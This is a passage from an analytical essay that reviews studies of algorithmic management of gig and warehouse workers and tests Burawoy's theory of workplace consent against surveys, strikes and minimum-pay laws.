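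Hilde Nagell's report for FEPS, a European centre-left think tank, provides more direct evidence from Norway. It links algorithmic management to lower autonomy, trust, motivation and job satisfaction, and to more stress. Employees reported these problems less where they had influence over decisions at work. Supporters of codetermination would hope for this result, but an employer that listens to staff about software probably treats them better in other ways too.

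### Drivers and warehouse workers in Sweden

In *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents*, Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues (2025) found much larger differences. They surveyed 978 Swedish drivers and warehouse employees between February and July 2024, and scored each person's exposure to algorithmic management with 11 questions on topics such as automated instructions, surveillance and shifts.

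After adjustment for age, income, contract and other characteristics, severe psychological distress was 1.5 times as common among moderately exposed workers as among those with little or no exposure, and 2.12 times as common among highly exposed workers. The unadjusted ratios imply that about 17% of workers with little or no exposure were in severe distress, compared with 27% of the moderately exposed and 46% of the highly exposed.

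Several things could explain why these figures are so much higher than Müller's. Nilsson and colleagues looked only at logistics, where software often sets the pace, and compared people at opposite ends of a scale. They didn't hold time pressure constant. They also recruited respondents mainly through Facebook and Instagram adverts, and only 84 people were in the highest group. Because they used a single score, their results can't separate the effects of surveillance from those of scheduling.

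*When Algorithms Manage Humans* (2025) distinguishes the intensity of control from its clarity, which is how transparent and predictable the rules are and whether workers can challenge a decision. It notes that most existing scales mainly measure intensity. A measure of intensity can't show whether workers understood the system they worked under. An algorithm might cut the same number of shifts for two drivers, but the one who can look up the reason and appeal may worry much less.

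### Online freelancers in Asia and Africa

Workers can report a lot of autonomy and a lot of strain in the same job. For *Good Gig, Bad Gig*, Wood, Graham and colleagues (2019) studied freelancers who used two large websites to find remote work, from data entry to programming. They interviewed 107 workers in the Philippines, Malaysia, Vietnam, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa between September 2014 and December 2015, and surveyed 679 in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

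In the survey, 72% of workers said they could choose or change the order of their tasks, and 74% said they could choose their methods. But 54% said they had to work at very high speed, 60% worked to tight deadlines and 54% lost sleep.

Wood and colleagues attribute freelancers' autonomy to clients rating only the finished job. But the same ratings opened the work to competitors worldwide, so freelancers promised quick delivery and took on several clients in case one disappeared. A Kenyan worker named Anita said, "when I want to sleep, I can sleep", but also recalled that her American clients kept her working in the middle of the night.

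Hours could be very long. James, another Kenyan, worked 78 hours a week at $3.50 an hour. Survey respondents spent an average of 16 unpaid hours a week looking for work.

Many freelancers welcomed monitoring because the platforms guaranteed payment for monitored hours, which protected them against clients who might refuse to pay. European employees with a regular salary get no such benefit from screenshots of their work.

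Wood and colleagues invited people of different countries, genders and skills to take the survey and paid them $3 to answer. The response rate was 30% on one platform and 7% on the other. The survey percentages are therefore a rough guide to how common each problem was, and the interviews are better evidence of why autonomy and overwork went together.

### Platform workers in Texas

Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) gives a bleaker picture, based on interviews with 95 American platform workers and a survey of 127 drivers and delivery workers in Texas. Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' association, hired a local platform worker in each of three cities to find respondents online, at airports and in restaurants. Respondents did not have to belong to the association. Between December 2022 and March 2023, 1,028 people opened the survey and 476 answered at least one question. After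 Human Rights Watch removed ineligible, fraudulent and extreme responses, 127 remained.

Sixty-five of the workers were fearful or very fearful of deactivation, and 40 had been deactivated. Nearly half of those 40 said the platform had eventually cleared them of wrongdoing. Ninety-five of the workers had struggled to afford housing in the past year. Median pay was $5.12 an hour after subtracting expenses and the value of benefits that employees get on top of their wages.

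Human Rights Watch states that these results don't represent all platform workers, and it couldn't check the earnings people reported. It also didn't measure overall stress or satisfaction, or ask why people had chosen the work. In a nationally representative Pew Research Center survey from 2021, which Human Rights Watch cites, 49% of current or recent platform workers gave control over their schedule as a major reason for doing the work. Some of the frightened drivers in Texas may well have valued that control too.

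### When unhappy workers leave

Surveys and interviews with drivers mostly reach people who still do the job. Wood and colleagues sought interviewees who had been active for at least six months. This made sense for learning about the work, but it left out anyone who disliked the work so much that they quit after a month.

Average satisfaction can rise even as a job gets worse, if the least satisfied workers quit. Suppose 60 couriers rate their satisfaction at 8 out of 10 and 40 rate it at 4, for an average of 6.4. The platform cuts pay, and everyone's satisfaction falls by a point. The 40 unhappy couriers then quit, and the next survey of the remaining 60 shows an average of 7.

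Workers can also move to a platform they find easier to bear. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) shows that 49% of online platform workers aged 50 to 65 faced leaderboards, compared with 70% of younger ones, and suggests that experienced workers may choose less closely managed platforms. If so, the workers who still face leaderboards include those who mind them least as well as those who couldn't leave.

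A better study would enrol workers on the day they sign up, before their first job, and keep paying them to answer questions after they leave. It could then report how the whole group fared, not only those who stayed.

### Getting used to the work

A driver whose pay falls from £20 an hour to £17 may be furious in March and fairly content by December. The driver may have found better hours to work, which is a real improvement, or may have just stopped expecting £20. A single survey in December would not record the earlier anger or show why it faded.

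Opinions about software can also change with experience. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes a gap between people's strong disapproval of AI managers in a survey and their experience of AI management in practice. Asking people whether they would like an AI manager is therefore a poor way to predict how they will feel about working under one.

Researchers could survey workers before an employer introduces a system and several times afterwards, and compare their answers with those from similar sites that don't use it. They could also ask about sleep and breaks, because those answers depend less on what workers expect. Each survey could also ask workers to rate the same short description of a job. If they rated it more generously after a year, they had probably come to expect less.

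### Who answers the questions

Drivers' forums and adverts about working conditions tend to attract people with complaints, while company research can over-represent satisfied workers. Ipsos (2026) studied 24 drivers and couriers for a report with Uber and notes that they do not represent app-based workers in general.

An unrepresentative sample easily distorts an average, but it distorts a comparison between groups only in certain cases. Suppose 1,000 workers are closely monitored and 1,000 aren't, and 20% of each group are distressed. If distressed workers answer a survey advert twice as often as others, 33% of respondents in both groups will be distressed, and the comparison will still be right. But if only monitored workers in distress answer twice as often, the survey will show 33% distressed among monitored workers and 20% among the rest, and monitoring will seem to cause distress when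 it doesn't.

Researchers can remedy this by drawing names at random from a complete list and working hard to reach those who don't reply. Phone surveys of employees come close to this. Only the platform company has a complete list of its workers, and Wood and colleagues note that researchers can't draw a proper random sample without its help. A regulator could require platforms to let independent researchers contact a random selection of current and former workers.

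### Satisfaction and fair terms

A worker can be satisfied with bad terms because every other job on offer is worse, or because those terms haven't harmed them yet. *AI Runs the Global Gig Economy. Governments Must Respond* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that an Indian platform worker who was injured on the job had to pay his own medical costs. The day before the injury, he might have said he was satisfied with the same terms.

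The Alibaba workers thought the machine shared out work much more fairly than the human distributor did, although both followed the same rule. Their opinion matters, because suspecting a colleague of favouritism is unpleasant, but it isn't evidence that one group got better work than the other.

Researchers could tell workers facts such as their hourly pay including waiting time, the company's share of each fare and what happens if they get hurt, and see whether their reported satisfaction changes. They could separately compare the terms of the work with a standard such as the minimum wage. Both results would be useful, because informed workers might still be satisfied with terms that fall below the standard.

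### The main studies compared

| Study | Workers | Design | Main result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norlander and colleagues | 79 limousine drivers | Random choice of which job to answer about | More enjoyment and market control with Uber; same motivation | Small; only drivers who did both jobs |
| Bai and co-authors | Alibaba warehouse workers | Random assignment to machine or human | Machine seemed fairer; faster picking | Tested only who gave out tasks |
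| Müller and colleagues | 27,242 European workers | Random phone survey, 2022 | Monitoring linked to slightly more stress | One point in time; no question on bonuses |
| Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani | Workers in 27 EU countries | Random phone survey, 2024–25 | Less discretion where software directs tasks and pace | One point in time |
| Nilsson and colleagues | 978 Swedish logistics employees | Survey through adverts, 2024 | Distress about twice as common under high exposure | Self-selected; one combined score |
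| Wood and colleagues | Online freelancers in Asia and Africa | 107 interviews, survey of 679 | High autonomy with lost sleep and long hours | Low response rates; interviews from 2014–15 |
| Human Rights Watch | 127 platform workers in Texas | Survey through a drivers' group, 2022–23 | About half feared deactivation | Not representative |

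## Whether consent explains work that people cannot afford to refuse

A bad shift was little threat to Burawoy's machinists, because they kept their base pay and the union made it hard to dismiss them. Many drivers and couriers have neither protection. They play similar games, but if they need tonight's earnings for the rent, fear would also explain why they work hard.

### The conditions that held at Allied

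Four conditions supported Burawoy's argument. The machinists had protected base pay, knew the rules of the bonus scheme, could usually reach the target on a reasonable job, and had stable employment with a chance of promotion. Little of the work that software now manages meets all four.

| | Protected base pay | Known rules | Winnable targets | Stable job with prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing | Only where a law or agreement sets a floor, which may leave out waiting | Bonus terms are public; dispatch is mostly hidden | Often, if enough requests arrive | No |
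| Food delivery | As for ride-hailing | As for ride-hailing | Often, but sometimes only over very long days | Rarely |
| Online freelancing | No | Scores and rankings are partly hidden | Hard to tell | A reputation, but tied to one website |
| Amazon warehouses | An hourly wage, for those who keep up | Workers know their rate, but targets change | For many, at high speed | Employee status and some promotion, but high turnover |

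Amazon's warehouses come closest, but the wage doesn't protect slow workers from being fired. Amazon told the National Labor Relations Board in 2018 that its system generated productivity warnings and termination notices without input from supervisors.

The lack of a wage floor doesn't rule out consent. A courier with no base pay may enjoy beating a friend's total as much as Archibald did in Budapest. But without that floor, hard work alone can't show that the courier consents.

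### How much workers depend on the app

People who work for the same app under the same rules can have very different reasons to obey it. For *Dependence and precarity in the platform economy* (2020), Schor, Attwood-Charles and colleagues interviewed 112 people in the Boston area who earned money through seven platforms, including Uber, Lyft, the delivery app Postmates and the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. Their experiences varied with how much they relied on the platform to pay for basic expenses. Those who used it to supplement another income were more satisfied, had more autonomy and generally earned more per hour.

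Schor and colleagues conclude that platforms free-ride on conventional employers. A driver can afford to turn down a bad trip when a main job at another company provides a salary and health insurance.

Some of this difference may reflect wealth, since two of the seven platforms were Airbnb and Turo, where people rent out homes and cars they already have. But experiences also differed among people on the same platform, which is better evidence that dependence matters.

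Drivers who depend more on a platform also have more to fear from deactivation. Suppose refusing a trip adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the account. A part-time driver who makes £60 a week and could replace that income in two weeks loses an average of 12p per refusal. A full-time driver who makes £600 a week and would need eight weeks loses an average of £4.80. If refusing a poor trip saves £3 worth of time, refusing is worthwhile for the part-timer but not for the full-timer. *Dependence and Heterogeneity in the Platform Labour Force* (Schor, 2021) argues, without the numbers, that fear of losing the work adds more to the software's control over dependent workers than over people with another job, a pension or family income.

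At least at Uber, most drivers work part-time. Schor and colleagues cite a study by Jonathan Hall and Alan Krueger in which 51% of Uber drivers worked 15 hours a week or less, 30% worked 16 to 34 hours, 12% worked 35 to 49 and 7% worked more than 50. If drivers in these groups averaged 8, 25, 42 and 55 hours, the 19% in the top two groups would supply about 43% of the total. A theory that is right only about part-timers could therefore be wrong about the drivers who supply nearly half of the hours.

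Other countries have a similar mixture. *Platform workers not by chance* sorts Italian platform workers into four groups of roughly equal size, by whether they have other employment and how much they depend on their platform earnings.

### "Algorithmic despotism" at Instacart

Dependence can't explain everything, because some apps put much more pressure on workers than others. For *Algorithmic Control in Platform Food Delivery Work*, Griesbach, Reich and colleagues (2019) surveyed 955 American delivery workers and interviewed 55 of them between October 2018 and February 2019. They compared Instacart, a grocery app whose workers also do the shopping, with apps such as DoorDash and Postmates.

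| | Mainly Instacart | Mainly another app |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery work is main income | 58% | 56% |
| Average hourly earnings, with tips | $13.09 | $13.51 |
| Average hours per week | 32 | 24 |
| Share of working time spent waiting | 20% | 13% |
| "App is fair to me", out of 7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Job satisfaction, out of 7 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

The two groups earned about the same and were about equally likely to rely on the work, but the Instacart workers were much less happy with it. Griesbach and colleagues attribute this to Instacart's control over their time and tasks. Workers with "early access" could claim the next week's shifts from 9 a.m. on Sunday, while everyone else waited until Wednesday, when often no shifts were left. To keep early access, workers had to work at least 90 hours over three weeks or average 25 hours each weekend. One worker, Erica, missed the Sunday opening by a minute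 and a half and got only about five hours for the following week.

Refusing an order also took effort. Instacart had no "decline" button, so the phone pinged for four minutes until the offer expired, and a worker who ignored four offers in a row was taken off the shift until they logged back in. A worker called Sara ignored the same badly paid order 27 times in one afternoon, which would come to 108 minutes of pinging if each offer lasted the full four minutes.

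Griesbach and colleagues call this "algorithmic despotism", but they apply the term only to Instacart. They also found plenty of consent, especially on the other apps. Robert, a father who delivered for Postmates to supplement his wife's income, kept a spreadsheet of restaurants to avoid and called the work one of the better jobs he'd ever had, though he said he didn't know anyone who could live on it.

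After the researchers controlled for workers' backgrounds, earnings, hours and waiting time, Instacart workers were still 1.2 points less satisfied. Relying on delivery as a main income made no clear difference to satisfaction. This fits poorly with the Boston study, but the two studies measured different things. A student who lives with their parents and earns only $100 a week, all of it from deliveries, counts as dependent on the app in the survey but won't go hungry without it.

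The study recruited respondents through Facebook adverts and groups, and a regional council of a union that represents grocery workers helped fund it. The research also coincided with a pay change in late 2018, when Instacart was replacing a rate of 40 cents per item with a formula it didn't disclose. Most of the interviewees who had worked under both systems earned less under the new one, so some of their unhappiness was probably about the pay cut. By the time the study came out, Instacart had also introduced an option to take orders without booking a shift.

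### Fear, gratitude and promotion at Amazon

Vallas, Johnston and Mommadova (2022), in *Prime suspect*, interviewed 46 Amazon warehouse workers in the United States. They found a highly coercive system, which they call "techno-economic despotism" because it combines tracking software with insecure employment. They also found that Amazon won many workers' consent, in three ways that Miszczyński and Zanoni (2025), in *Coercion and Consent under Techno-Economic Despotism*, summarise:

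- *Normative control* offers symbolic rewards and encourages people to see themselves as diligent workers.
- *Relational control* draws on their gratitude to Amazon for hiring them.
- *Governmental control* treats them as individuals who can choose to invest in the job and move up.

Vallas and colleagues argue that this mixture works because different controls appeal to groups in different positions. A picker on a timed scanner may mostly feel the threat of dismissal, while a colleague who trains new staff may hope for promotion. The study's 46 interviews can show that these responses exist, but not how common each is.

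Gratitude makes it hard to separate consent from coercion. Someone hired after three months behind on the bills may feel real loyalty to the company, and work hard out of loyalty rather than fear. But that loyalty comes from how bad the alternative was, not from a game on Amazon's warehouse floor, and it might fade if other local employers started offering decent jobs.

Miszczyński and Zanoni use interviews from 2019 to study Amazon's oldest Polish warehouse, near Poznań. They argue that the work estranged people from what they did and from each other, but that workers consented to this because the job also gave them money to spend, respect as individuals and rights they could enforce. In 2020, Polish labour inspectors found breaches of labour law at 68% of the employers they checked, and late payment of wages at 19%. Inspectors probably don't choose employers at random, but in a labour market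 like that, an employer can earn some loyalty just by paying on time.

Workers need not be misled to give this kind of consent. In a doctoral thesis on couriers, Seehaus (2024) similarly argues that couriers who don't think of themselves as working class are mostly describing their real circumstances, such as a move up from a worse job. Pérez-de-Guzmán Padrón, Serrano-Pascual and Iglesias-Onofrio (2024) are more suspicious. In *The active production of consent for employment precarity*, a study of Spanish delivery riders, they write of the "euphemisation of coercion", which suggests that gentle language makes compulsion harder to recognise. Both accounts could be true of the same rider, who may be better off than in the last job and still mistake a threat for an opportunity.

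### Playing by hidden rules

Online freelancers can have more skill and choice than pickers, but often know less about how the software judges them. Hatim Rahman's *The Invisible Cage* (2021) draws on more than three years of interviews, documents and observation from a large freelancing platform. The platform wanted ratings that better distinguished between freelancers, so it introduced a score and kept the formula secret. Freelancers knew the score affected their chances of work but couldn't tell what would raise it.

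Some freelancers experimented to find out how they were scored, while others did less on the platform. Their response depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform and whether their score had already fallen. Rahman calls this form of control an "invisible cage" because freelancers could not predict the criteria for success or changes to them.

The freelancers who experimented seem to be playing a kind of game, but it differs from making out. A machinist who fell from 130% to 110% could check the tool, the metal and the time spent waiting for a crane. A translator whose score falls from 92 to 85 in a month when every client was pleased has nothing comparable to check. The translator might reply faster, lower the price or avoid small jobs, and never learn which of these helped.

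Minotakis argues that hidden rules change the game without ending it. Couriers still try to work out the best place to wait and the best share of offers to decline, and they compete with each other. But Burawoy's machinists had clear standards, whereas couriers may suddenly find that the pay has changed and what they worked out no longer applies. He thinks this makes consent more precarious, because frustration with the software can contribute to a dispute with management. The argument is plausible but theoretical, and comes from a conference presentation with no new fieldwork. *Melting consent* (2025) also extends Burawoy's framework to platform food delivery.

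Customers add to the uncertainty. For *Consent and Contestation*, Schor, Tirrell and Vallas (2023) interviewed 70 drivers, grocery shoppers and couriers, who faced fraud, harassment and "tip baiting". In tip baiting, a customer promises a large tip to get quick service and then withdraws it, so workers may be unable to predict what a job will pay even if the app publishes all its rules.

### Who leaves

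Workers who play the games should stay in the job if games produced lasting consent. If people work because they need the money, those with no savings should stay even if they enjoy the work very little.

The high turnover described earlier among Uber drivers is a problem for strong versions of both ideas. Turnover is also high in Amazon's warehouses. Jodi Kantor, Karen Weise and Grace Ashford reported in the *New York Times* in 2021 that turnover among Amazon's hourly workers was about 150% a year even before the pandemic. Many workers could still have stayed. In a warehouse with 1,000 jobs, for example, 700 people could stay all year while the other 300 jobs each changed hands five times. The figure also combines people who quit with people whom Amazon dismissed, so it is weak evidence of how many found the work unbearable.

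The same investigation reported that Jeff Bezos did not want an entrenched workforce, and that guaranteed pay rises stopped after three years. A company that plans for people to leave needs their effort for a few months but does not need their long-term loyalty. This weakens Burawoy's larger claim more than his claim about effort, since the relation between employer and worker in such a warehouse continues largely because new recruits keep arriving.

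A better test would compare drivers with similar savings and similar outside jobs. If those who set themselves goals stayed longer than those who didn't, that would favour the games as an explanation.

### Strikes and log-offs

In August 2016, Deliveroo riders in London stopped work over a plan to replace £7 an hour plus £1 per delivery with a flat £3.75 per delivery. The two schemes pay the same at about two and a half deliveries an hour:

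7 + deliveries = 3.75 × deliveries

A rider who made two deliveries an hour would drop from £9 to £7.50, while one who made three would rise from £10 to £11.25. Burawoy's theory fits the strike quite well, since the company was taking away the protected pay that consent is supposed to depend on. But self-interest also explains why slower riders objected. It would help to know how many of the strikers usually made three deliveries an hour, because those riders stood to gain from the change unless they expected business to slow down.

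Woodcock (2021), in *The Limits of Algorithmic Management*, thinks such strikes show how weak a platform's control is. A platform that treats its riders as contractors can't call them in for a disciplinary meeting without looking like an employer, and it has few managers to deal with riders who all stop work at once. When Woodcock and a rider collected their own data on the job, they found low pay and danger, which riders already knew about. That counts against the idea that the work hides exploitation from the people who do it.

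The absence of strikes is harder to interpret because Polish law requires so many workers to support a strike that a large and angry minority can't call one. Miszczyński and Zanoni report that no Amazon warehouse in Poland had held a successful strike ballot, despite growing protests over pay at the Poznań site in 2022.

Votes against a union raise a similar problem. At Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, labour officials called for a second election because of claims that the company had illegally influenced the first. Wiggin, a researcher quoted in The American Prospect (2025), argues that Amazon used its management software against the union drive there. If Wiggin is right, a vote against the union isn't straightforward evidence of consent.

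Some log-offs are both a strike and a game. In 2019 the television station WJLA filmed drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, switching off their apps together so that the apparent shortage would push up the surge price. A few minutes later they switched the apps back on and took the passengers. The drivers knew the rules well and were playing to win, but they were also acting together because they thought the fares were too low.

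### When pay per trip changes

Scrapping a bonus is a less clear test of consent on a platform than it would have been at Allied. Drivers who carry on may enjoy the target, but those with fixed bills might work even longer to make up the lost money.

Researchers have more evidence on ordinary fares than on bonuses. *Labor Market Equilibration* (2017), by Uber's Jonathan Hall with John Horton and Daniel Knoepfle, examined changes to Uber's fares across American cities. When fares rose, drivers earned more per hour and worked more hours. The extra driving led to longer waits between passengers, and within a couple of months hourly earnings had returned to about their earlier level.

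On average, drivers worked more when pay rose, as the simple payment account predicts. If need had dominated, they should have worked less, because higher fares would have let them earn what they needed sooner. But an average can combine opposite responses. If eight part-timers each add two hours and two full-timers each cut five, total hours still rise by six.

Games could still lead workers to put in extra effort. The trouser workers in India kept trying to meet targets without a bonus, but they had a fixed daily wage and little fear of dismissal, so their behaviour is poor evidence about people in a weaker position.

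### Minimum pay in New York and Seattle

A legal minimum for pay restores one of the conditions that held at Allied. In Burawoy's account, employers who can no longer rely on workers' desperation have to persuade them instead. New York City set minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers from February 2019 and for app-based food couriers from December 2023. Both rules took waiting time into account.

The platforms mostly responded by limiting who could work. Under the drivers' rule, the minimum pay for each trip depended on the share of their time drivers spent with passengers. In a simplified version, a company must pay an average of $27 for each hour online. If drivers have passengers half the time, the company must pay $54 for each hour with passengers. If they have passengers 60% of the time, it must pay only $45. A company can therefore save money by keeping surplus drivers offline, and both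 Lyft and Uber began restricting access within the year. Delivery apps did much the same after the couriers' rule took effect.

A courier with a minimum wage can afford to decline a bad order, but may accept it anyway to protect their place in the queue for next week's hours. This is closer to coercion than to persuasion, although competing for those hours could also become a game. New York restored the pay floor that workers had at Allied, the factory Burawoy studied, but not their job security, so the result is a limited test of his theory.

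A law also has to be enforced before anyone can study its effects. *New York protects gig workers. California does not* (Peterson, 2026) describes a $131.5 million settlement in September 2026 over DoorDash's chronic underpayment and late payment of couriers in the city. Researchers who assume that every courier received the minimum pay would misjudge its effects.

Seattle set minimum pay for each delivery in January 2024, without limiting how many people could log on. In *Delivering Higher Pay?* (2025), Yuan An, Andrew Garin and Brian Kovak found that pay per delivery rose, although lower tips offset part of the gain. Established drivers completed fewer deliveries and spent more time idle, so their monthly earnings stayed about the same, and they were no more likely to quit.

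The longer idle time suggests that drivers made fewer deliveries because they couldn't get the orders they wanted, rather than because they felt free to take it easy. Better pay had probably attracted competitors. Only a rule that raised drivers' weekly income would show how they behave once they need the next order less.

### If obedience and resistance both count

If drivers who obey the app and drivers who cheat it both count as consenting, only drivers who quit could be evidence against the theory. Even quitting may not count if researchers treat the drivers who stay as proof of the theory.

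Minotakis suggests treating consent and coercion as a "precarious continuum", which makes the theory even harder to test because any behaviour can be placed somewhere on it. It would be better to measure separately how badly workers need the money and how much they care about the game.

A city could run this experiment with 1,000 full-time drivers. Researchers would first record which drivers set themselves goals, such as 25 trips a night. The city would then pay a randomly chosen half of them $200 a week for six months, whether or not they drove.

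If the drivers had kept working because they needed the income, those who received the money should refuse more bad trips and go home earlier, whether or not they had goals. If the games had kept them working, those with goals should pursue them almost as hard as before, while those without goals should work less. If only the pay for the next trip mattered, neither group should change much, because that pay would stay the same.

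Burawoy's claim about effort would be wrong about the drivers if they dropped their goals as soon as they could cover the rent. This would be true whether they reached 25 trips by following the app's directions or by tricking it.

His claim that players accept the rules needs a separate test. The researchers could ask the same drivers to vote in secret on whether the company should have to show them how it sets their pay, then check whether drivers who try to complete 25 trips a night vote differently from the rest.
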